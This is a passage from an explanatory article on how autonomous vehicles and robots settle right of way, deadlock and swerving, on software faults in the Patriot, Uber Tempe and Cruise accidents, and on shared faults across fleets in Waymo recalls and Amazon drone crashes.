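P(collision) = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

If one car moves with probability p₁ = 0.9 in each round and the other with probability p₂ = 0.01, the chance that both move at once is about 1%, and the average wait is 1.1 rounds. This combination is far better than two identical cars can achieve at any setting. A give-way rule makes the difference as large as possible, with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so one car goes immediately and the other never tries to go first.

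MotorBiscuit reports that Waymo has new settings meant to make its cars "confidently assertive", which a representative called "really necessary" for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. Such settings raise p, which works well against a hesitant driver. But an update that reaches the whole fleet raises p in every Waymo, so when two of them meet, both have moved down the table.

The model is harsh in one respect, because real cars that set off at the same moment can brake. Suppose that when both go, they collide only with probability q and otherwise stop and start again. Then

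P(collision) = p²q / (2p(1 − p) + p²q)

E(rounds) = 1 / (2p(1 − p) + p²q)

If each car starts with probability p = 0.5 in each round, and the chance that they collide when both start is q = 0.01, the overall chance of a collision is 0.5% and the average wait is 2 rounds. Two cars that can't stop in time would need p = 0.01 to be as safe, and would wait 50 rounds on average. Being able to stop after starting therefore helps much more than being reluctant to start. But stopping in time depends on speed and room, and the Waymo in Los Angeles hit the delivery robot even though it braked hard.

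Settling who goes first doesn't remove all the danger. In San Francisco in December 2025, a Waymo stopped on a narrow street to let an oncoming pickup through, and the pickup scraped it while passing, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13451*. In a car park, one Waymo stopped to yield to an SUV, and another Waymo then pulled up in front of it. Waymo told NHTSA that the SUV backed up and hit the Waymo that had yielded.

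### Circular waiting

Three or more machines can get stuck even if no two of them block each other. This can happen on a tiny roundabout with three sections, each just big enough for one car. Car A is in section 1 and needs section 2. Car B is in section 2 and needs section 3. Car C is in section 3 and needs section 1. Each car's planner lets it move only when the section ahead is empty, so none of them moves.

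Computer scientists ran into this problem in the 1960s, when programs held one piece of equipment while waiting for another. In 1971 Edward Coffman and two colleagues set out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | At the roundabout | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two cars can't occupy the same section | Impossible with solid objects |
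| Hold and wait | Each car keeps its own section while it waits for the next | Let cars enter only when their whole route is clear |
| No pre-emption | Nothing can take a section away from the car in it | Have a person or a remote operator move a car |
| Circular wait | A waits for B, B for C, and C for A | Fix the order in which cars claim the sections |

The last remedy is to make every car claim the sections it needs in numerical order. Car C needs sections 3 and 1, so it must claim section 1 before it can enter section 3. Car A already holds section 1, so C stays outside the roundabout. B can then move into section 3, which frees section 2 for A.

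Software can keep each car out until its whole route is clear. The same rule applies to the painted boxes at busy junctions, which drivers may not enter unless their exit is free. This reduces capacity, because space stands empty while cars wait. The software must also know in advance how much space a manoeuvre will take, which is hard for a multi-point turn between parked cars.

In San Francisco, an employee removed the third condition by manually backing up the sideways Waymo. Sending a person always works eventually, but the machines stay stuck until someone arrives.

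The Cybercab in Austin was blocked by one Waymo in front and another behind. The Waymo behind couldn't advance until the Cybercab did. The Waymo in front could have freed everyone by reversing, but according to Dowling, it would have had to back up towards the traffic lights where it had just turned. Zhou describes a video from November 2024 that shows a similar situation in San Francisco. Two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van, and a third, coming the other way, had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van. The easiest solution would have been for the third Waymo to back up, but a fourth had pulled in behind it.

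Circular waits are hard to detect from any one car. Car A's software can tell that it is waiting for B, but it can't easily tell that B is waiting for C and C is waiting for A, particularly if B blocks the view. A planner that treats B as ordinary slow traffic will wait indefinitely. Breaking the circle requires either a wider view, such as a roadside system that coordinates the cars, or a time limit after which a car gives up its place. Time limits bring back the symmetry problem, because identical cars with identical limits will all give up at the same moment.

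### Swerving the same way

Machines can also fail to settle who goes first while both keep moving, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side. The person who filmed the October standoff in Austin described something similar, with cars moving back and forth and making no progress.

This happens because each machine corrects for the whole problem on its own. Suppose two delivery robots approach head-on and need 2 m of sideways clearance to pass. Each robot's software assumes the other will hold its course, so each plans to swerve 2 m to its own right, for a total of 4 m. At the next update, each robot's software detects that the other's swerve alone provides enough clearance, so both return to the straight line. Their clearance is now zero, both plan to swerve again, and the cycle continues until they touch or stop.

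Two vehicles weaving in step are not necessarily trying to settle who goes first. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two Waymos zigzagging through a two-lane tunnel, changing lanes at the same time. They were travelling in the same direction, and nothing in the anecdote suggests that either was trying to avoid the other.

Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha published a remedy in 2008, the reciprocal velocity obstacle. It builds on an older idea, the velocity obstacle, which is the set of all velocities that would lead machine A into machine B if B kept its present velocity. Write p_A and p_B for their positions, v_B for B's velocity and R for the distance between their centres at which they touch. A velocity v belongs to the set if

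|p_B − p_A + (v_B − v)·t| < R for some time t > 0

A machine that simply picks a velocity outside this set makes the whole correction by itself, which is what causes the oscillation. Under the reciprocal method, A instead picks the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the set:

new velocity = ½ · (current velocity + safe velocity)

In effect, A makes half the correction and leaves the other half to B. Whether two machines collide depends only on their velocity relative to each other, v_A − v_B. Let w be the change in relative velocity that would make the encounter safe. If A changes its velocity by w/2 and B changes its own by −w/2, the relative velocity becomes

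(v_A + w/2) − (v_B − w/2) = v_A − v_B + w

which is exactly the safe value. Neither machine has a reason to swing back at the next update, because undoing its half would bring the danger back.

The guarantee holds only if both machines use the method, measure the same positions and velocities, and choose to pass on the same side. If B supplies a share c of the correction instead of one half, the total is (½ + c)·w, which falls short whenever c is below one half. The table shows this for the two robots. "Whole" means a robot makes up the full 2 m given the other's last plan. "Half" means it closes half of any shortfall or gives back half of any excess.

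| Robot A | Robot B | Planned clearance after updates 1 to 4 (2 m needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 4 m, 0 m, 4 m, 0 m |
| Half | Half | 2 m, 2 m, 2 m, 2 m |
| Half | Holds its course | 1 m, 1.5 m, 1.75 m, 1.88 m |
| Half | Whole | 3 m, 1.5 m, 2.25 m, 1.88 m |
| Half, to its right | Half, to its left | 0 m, 0 m, 0 m, 0 m |

Some of these failures are mild. If B holds its course, the shortfall halves with every update, so a robot that replans ten times a second gets within a few centimetres of the required clearance in about half a second. A small safety margin covers the rest, provided A detects B early enough. If B makes the whole correction, the clearance swings above and below 2 m but settles.

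The outcome in the last row is much worse. If two robots face each other and one swerves to its left while the other swerves to its right, both move towards the same side of the corridor. Each correction cancels the other, no matter how long they continue. Talos and Caroline did this in 2007.

The method therefore suits a warehouse or a drone show, where one operator can install the same software in every machine. In Austin, three companies' cars share the streets without communicating with one another, according to 快科技, so there is no guarantee that another company's car will make its half of the correction. A planner could make the whole correction whenever it meets an unfamiliar machine, which is safe if the other machine holds its course. But if the other machine's planner does the same, the result is again the one in the first row of the table.

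## Programming errors that have killed or injured people

A right-of-way rule is no use if one machine's software gets the other's position or movement wrong. Such errors have killed and injured people, and investigators have traced three of them in detail from the software to the casualties. Each accident involved one automated system and human victims, but the same errors could make one machine hit another.

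### Dhahran, 1991: a clock that ran slow

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot air defence battery, which tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down, was protecting the nearby air base but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traces the failure to how the software converted time.

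The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a missile's position, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… (binary)

The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long, so it had to cut the digits off. GAO's figures fit a register that kept 23 binary places after the point. One tenth of 2²³ is 838,860.8, and the computer dropped the 0.8. Each tick of the clock therefore lost

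0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 s

This is less than a ten-millionth of a second, but the clock ticked 36,000 times an hour. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

The radar used this time to set its range gate, the area of sky in which it would next look for the missile. The software calculated the gate's position from the missile's last detection, its velocity and the time, and ignored echoes from anywhere else. A timing error moved the gate by

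shift = missile speed × timing error

| Hours running | Timing error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Army officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. The shift at that point was 137 m, which implies a gate about 275 m wide. After 100 hours the shift was 687 m, two and a half times the gate's width. That figure assumes a missile travelling at about 2,000 m/s. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 mph, the shift would be about 575 m, still far more than the 137 m needed to lose the target.

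The clock error should have mostly cancelled out. To predict a missile's next position, software needs only the time between two moments close together, and two readings from the same slow clock have almost the same error. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, offered an explanation in *SIAM News* in 1992. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to the software but hadn't inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software could then subtract a time converted the old way from one converted the new way, which left almost the whole error in the result.

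The time conversion bug did little harm in the use the designers planned. They built the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph, and expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at a time. With a gate of the same width, it could have run for about 60 hours before losing a 1,500 mph target. In Saudi Arabia, the Army used it against much faster missiles and left it running for days.

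An endurance test, which the Army ran after the war, or a simple calculation would have exposed the bug. On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50 percent after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate this. They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

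With a similar clock error, two autonomous cars that send each other their positions by radio could misjudge where the other is. If one had been running for 100 hours and the other had just restarted, their clocks would differ by 0.34 s. At 15 m/s, each car would be about 5 m from where the other's software expects it, more than the length of a typical car. If both had restarted at the same moment, the errors would cancel, so the fault is easy to miss in a test that starts both cars together. The cars can avoid it by regularly correcting their clocks against a shared source, such as satellite time.

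### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a past

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no failure of the sensors or other equipment (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. The car had plenty of room to stop, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road.

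Uber's software gave each object a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and used the label to predict where the object was going. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It refined the prediction using the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions if the label changed. Calculating a velocity requires at least two positions, so after each change of label the software generally treated Herzberg as standing still.

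| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
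| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software detects an emergency |

Keeping her past positions might not have been enough. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the software used her recent positions but still predicted that she would travel along the road, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. The correct label would have helped only partly, because the designers had not given pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. The software could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

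At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner plotted a path to the right around the apparently stationary object, but Herzberg was walking in that direction. Three-tenths of a second later the path no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, the same concern that led MIT to set its high speed threshold in 2007. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the driver took over, but it did not warn her that the delay had begun. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg 0.2 seconds later at 39 mph.

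Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered at least as much as the delay. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. If it had started braking at once under the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph. These estimates ignore the brakes' response time, so the real speeds would have been a little higher.

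The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software disabled it while driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It began braking 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. Much of the benefit came from braking immediately and hard, which gave her time to walk clear. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

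The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and did not brake until after the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

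Uber's design relied heavily on that driver. The company had removed a second employee from its test cars about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the video from inside them. The NTSB listed Uber's poor management of these risks as a contributing cause, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight. It also noted that people are very bad at watching for rare failures, and get worse as the failures become rarer. Uber should therefore have planned for a distracted safety driver.

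The software's errors were mainly specification errors. Its designers had specified that it discard past positions, assign pedestrians no goal of crossing and delay braking. A test with a person crossing mid-block would probably have exposed these errors. Uber knew that people crossed this way, since it trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies and taught them to watch for jaywalkers. A simpler check would be to feed the tracking software an object moving steadily sideways, change the object's label every few readings and see whether the predicted path stays the same.

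Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to account for jaywalking, and it removed the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

A delivery robot crossing the same road might also have been hit. Uber's software had no category for delivery robots, so it could easily have labelled one "other". It treated every object with that label as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Detecting the robot correctly and consistently would not have helped, because the software assigned no direction of travel to "other" objects. If the robot was also programmed on the assumption that the car would give way, neither machine would have reacted in time. The delay would also be more dangerous between two fast machines. Two cars approaching each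 other head-on at 43 mph, each with a one-second delay, would together travel almost 39 m before either began to brake.

### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong response to an impact

On October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), leaving her severely injured.

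Cruise commissioned two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with its regulators, with parts of the technical report blacked out. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew different lessons from them. He suggests assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

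After an impact, Cruise's software worked out which part of the car had been involved by checking where its tracking software had placed the other object just before contact. The pedestrian was so close to the front bumper that the car's body hid all of her from the lidar except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

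This mistake determined what the car did next. Cruise's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact they required the car to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and reached 7.7 mph.

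The pedestrian's legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. It stopped the car because the wheels were turning at different speeds, which it treated as a vehicle fault. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's consultants called the misread impact the root cause of this second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Avoiding either error would probably have kept the car where it was. The software also failed to keep the right label on the pedestrian, but unlike in Tempe, this did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a person.

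Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults. As in the Tempe crash, the error was in the specification. The designers allowed a car that might have hit a person to move before establishing where that person was. Koopman calls this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that is inadequate even though nothing in it has broken. The error in the map label was in the data, not the code.

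A test with a dummy lying against the front bumper, where the lidar couldn't detect it, might have exposed the problem. Koopman also recommends a rule that a car must not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be under the car. Waiting for a person to check would have been a simple way to apply this rule. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Stopped cars block traffic, however, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise blockages may have encouraged the company to clear the road quickly.

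The two analyses also differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. The car sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. Because no system reacts instantly, avoiding her from the point when she landed was possible only in theory.

But the Cruise car had an earlier warning. Its camera recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph (7.9 m/s) and was about 23 m from its own point of impact. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², it could have stopped in about 9 m. Exponent writes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but its measurements suggest that the car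 could have stopped in time. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it considered only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was rare, but a collision in the next lane is a good reason to slow down.

If the Cruise car had hit a delivery robot instead, it would have followed the same rules and could have dragged the robot under its wheels. If two driverless cars collided, both might judge that they had suffered a side impact, try to clear the road by moving to the same outer lane, and collide again. Each company would need to test how its machines respond to a crash when the other machine is also responding.

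### Counting bugs in driving software

These accidents show how an error can injure someone, but not which errors are common. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Joshua Garcia and colleagues examined 16,851 publicly recorded changes to two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. They identified 499 bugs, which they sorted into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. The most common causes were mistakes in implementing algorithms and wrong configuration settings.

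A larger study, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, followed in 2025. Yuntianyi Chen and colleagues, including Garcia, collected 1,331 bug fixes from the same two systems and sorted them into 15 patterns by how the text of the code changed and 27 by what the change did. Fixes to path planning, data flow and configuration were among the most frequent. Configuration was prominent in both studies, which matters because a correct program can still behave dangerously with one wrong setting.

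The later study covered more years and collected its cases differently, so the rise from 499 to 1,331 doesn't show that the software got worse. Both totals count a typo in a display the same as an error in the brakes, so neither measures danger. The studies include only problems that developers found and fixed. Uber's practice of discarding past positions might not have been counted before the crash, because the code worked as planned. Errors in learned models are also hard to count this way, because developers often correct them by changing the training data.

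### Errors without a faulty line

Investigators of the Dhahran attack could identify the exact instructions that caused the timing error. A learned model's output depends on a very large number of numerical weights set during training. Each weight affects many outputs, so investigators usually can't trace a wrong answer to a single weight.

Small changes in the input can also make such errors appear and disappear. A classifier typically gives each possible label a score and reports the highest. Suppose it scores a woman pushing a bicycle at 0.36 for vehicle, 0.33 for bicycle and 0.31 for other. A slightly different view as she takes another step might lower the vehicle score to 0.34 and raise the bicycle score to 0.35. The rest of the software then receives a different label, even though the scores have barely changed. The NTSB doesn't describe how Uber's software computed its labels, but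 the classifier's changing labels fit this pattern.

A small error in a learned model can therefore become a large one when ordinary code depends on it. Suppose the label changes with probability r at each update, independently of earlier changes. The chance that it stays the same for n updates in a row is

P(no change) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If the label has a 10% chance of changing at each update, and there are ten updates a second, it lasts a full second only 35% of the time. Better training that cuts the chance to 1% raises this to 90%, but the software still loses an object's past positions in one second out of ten. Keeping those positions when the label changes prevents the loss, however often the label changes. So the best fix may be in the code around a learned model, even when the model made the original mistake.

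A learned model can also contribute to danger when its prediction is correct. Cruise used one to predict how people and vehicles would move. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, she had crossed the Cruise car's lane. The model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so a test that scored only the accuracy of its predictions would have counted this one as a success. But based on that prediction, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that speeding up leaves less time to react to a surprise.

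Repairs to a trained model are also harder to check than repairs to conventional code. GAO's auditors confirmed the Patriot correction by redoing the key calculations for longer running times. Retraining a model can change its answers in situations unrelated to the original mistake, so developers have to repeat their old tests as well as the new one. Replaying a single crash shows only that the new version handles that crash. Developers get better evidence by varying the person's speed, angle, clothing and surroundings, as Volvo did with speed and angle in its 20 simulated walks, though even a large set of variations can miss the conditions that cause a later accident.

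## One fault in many machines at once

A common fault is one defect present in many machines, so that they fail in the same way in the same situation. A software update, including a retrained model, goes to every machine in a fleet, along with any mistake it contains. Because the copies of a program are identical, an input that makes one fail will generally make the others fail as well. Mechanical products can also have common faults, such as a batch of weak brake hoses, but the hoses wear differently and burst at different times.

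### Losing the second chance

When two machines are on course to collide, usually either one can prevent it by braking or steering away. A collision therefore needs two failures. Suppose each machine fails to avoid the other once in 10,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, so that one machine's failure makes the other's no more likely, both fail in

(1/10,000)² = 1/100,000,000

of encounters, or once in 100 million. Now suppose that some of each machine's failures come from a common fault that affects both at once. Let p stand for the chance that one machine fails and β for the share of its failures that the other machine has too. Then

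P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

The term βp covers shared failures, and the rest covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Engineers have used the share β, called the beta factor, since the 1970s to estimate how often backup equipment in nuclear plants fails together with the equipment it backs up.

| Share of failures in common, β | Both machines fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million encounters |
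| 0.01% | 50 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, collisions are about a thousand times as frequent as they would be with independent failures, even though each machine fails at the same rate. Even a share of 0.01% doubles the number of collisions.

Suppose 4,000 driverless cars each have 20 encounters a day with another car in the fleet, for a total of 40,000 encounters a day. If failures were independent, two of the cars would collide about once in seven years. If a tenth of failures were shared, two would collide every two and a half days. These figures are invented, but they show why a fleet's good record among human drivers is weak evidence about how its cars will fare with one another. That record helps to estimate p but provides very little information about β.

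The value of β depends on how often both machines face the same difficulty. Two cars that meet head-on face opposite directions, so low sun that dazzles one car's cameras is behind the other car. Heavy rain, a wrong map or a faulty rule for narrow streets affects both. Two cars of a company's new model could be an especially bad case, because each may fail to recognise the other if the training data contains few pictures of that model.

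No published investigation has traced a collision between two machines to a fault they shared. In the documented cases, several machines each hit the same object, misread the same kind of situation or shut down in the same way. These cases are evidence that copies of a machine fail together, and the formula gives the consequence when such copies meet.

### The same obstacle, minutes apart

The two Waymos that hit one towed pickup in Phoenix in December 2023 had the same error in their prediction software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck instead of following behind it. The tow truck drove on after the first collision, which left the pickup in the path of the second Waymo.

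Waymo told the regulator that its cars were exceptionally unlikely to meet a vehicle towed like this. That is probably true of a random trip, but the risk was higher on that road that day, because every Waymo that came up behind the pickup could make the same wrong prediction. A rare situation can therefore cause a cluster of accidents.

Two Amazon delivery drones had a similar pair of accidents on October 1, 2025, in Tolleson, Arizona. Both were MK30s, six-propeller aircraft that weigh about 80 pounds (36 kg) and fly without a pilot steering. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the US investigators' records, gives the sequence of events. Amazon's ground crew scanned the surrounding rooftops for obstructions at about 6:58 am and found none. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers at a building site raised a mobile crane, and Amazon's next scan wasn't due until around midday.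 At 9:49 a drone on a planned route about 200 feet (61 m) above the ground hit the crane, which was extended to 197 feet by its operator's estimate.

The operator stopped work to look at the damage, and a second drone then hit the crane at about 9:58. According to flight data in NTSB Reports (2025), the second drone had left Amazon's delivery centre at 9:56, about seven minutes after the first impact. It could have been kept on the ground by an automatic hold on departures when the first drone stopped transmitting. Both drones' batteries caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, though Gizmodo reports that one person was examined for smoke inhalation.

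After an internal review, Amazon said "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The company promised to change its procedures to allow for moving obstacles. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association disagreed with Amazon's assessment. It told the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to "a systemic problem", according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The NTSB has published factual reports on both flights but no probable cause.

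Amazon could be right that every component worked as designed, and the pilots' association could also be right. According to the same article, the MK30 is designed to make a contingency landing when it encounters an unexpected obstacle, yet neither drone avoided a large crane in daylight with ten miles of visibility. Either the drones' obstacle detection failed twice, or Amazon had not designed it to detect a crane boom at cruising height. If it was not designed to do so, the drones relied on a survey that was nearly three hours old, and every drone on that route shared the omission.

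### Two drones that shut down in the air

Two MK30s crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on December 16, 2024. A drone returning from a practice delivery began its landing sequence, cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell to the ground. Four minutes later another did the same at 183 feet (56 m). *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, attributes the crashes to lidar readings that falsely indicated the drones had landed, which led the software to switch off the propellers. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, a software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain.

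Sources disagree about the role of rain. Bloomberg describes the drones as flying through light rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause statement reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* cites "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention weather. The accounts agree that the update led to wrong altitude readings, which is enough to make this a shared fault. The trigger still matters for the repair, because a filter for raindrops may not help against other triggers. Amazon later found that dust near Phoenix could also disturb the altitude readings in rare cases.

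A second dispute is over whether a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new drone lacked a backup that might have prevented the crashes. An Amazon spokesperson called the report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented an accident. She added that Amazon had found other ways to replicate the switches and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors.

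If Bloomberg's description of the voting rule is correct, the critics have the better argument about these two crashes, because at 217 feet both switches would have been extended and would have outvoted the lidar. Amazon's wider claim that the new design is safer could still be true. Voting protects best when the sensors fail for different reasons, and under the old rule mud or ice could have jammed both switches in the pressed position, where they would have outvoted a working lidar.

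Amazon changed the altitude-sensing system, and the FAA approved the changes in March 2025. The spokesperson said the drones now used several sensor inputs so that one false lidar reading could not cause an accident, but she declined to explain how.

### A fleet of identical cars

Waymo's recall reports show the same pattern on a larger scale. When a recall is over a badly made part, the manufacturer often estimates that only some of the recalled products have the defect. In each of the four reports in the table, Waymo's estimate was 100%, because every recalled car ran the affected software.

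| Report filed | Driving systems | Fault | From first listed event to last car changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction for a vehicle towed at an angle | 32 days |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Setting off again while a school bus was still signalling others to stop | 56 days |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for deep water on faster roads | Same day, by restricting where cars drove |
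| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 79 days |

Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls* lists six recalls from 2024 to August 2026, affecting 13,057 vehicles. This total counts many cars more than once, since the largest recall covered 3,871.

The construction-zone fault appeared in clusters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. On June 8, Waymo decided to issue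 a recall, and it updated the whole fleet between June 16 and June 29.

The update did not end the problem. In November 2026 Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Days earlier, California had barred its cars from the state's freeways (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). The state's regulator said that three Waymos had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

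Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and said it was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That page gives 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 and describes this as the company's entire driverless fleet.

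The school bus fault shows how an improvement to one part of the software can create a shared fault elsewhere. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event followed on September 22.

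### Programs written separately

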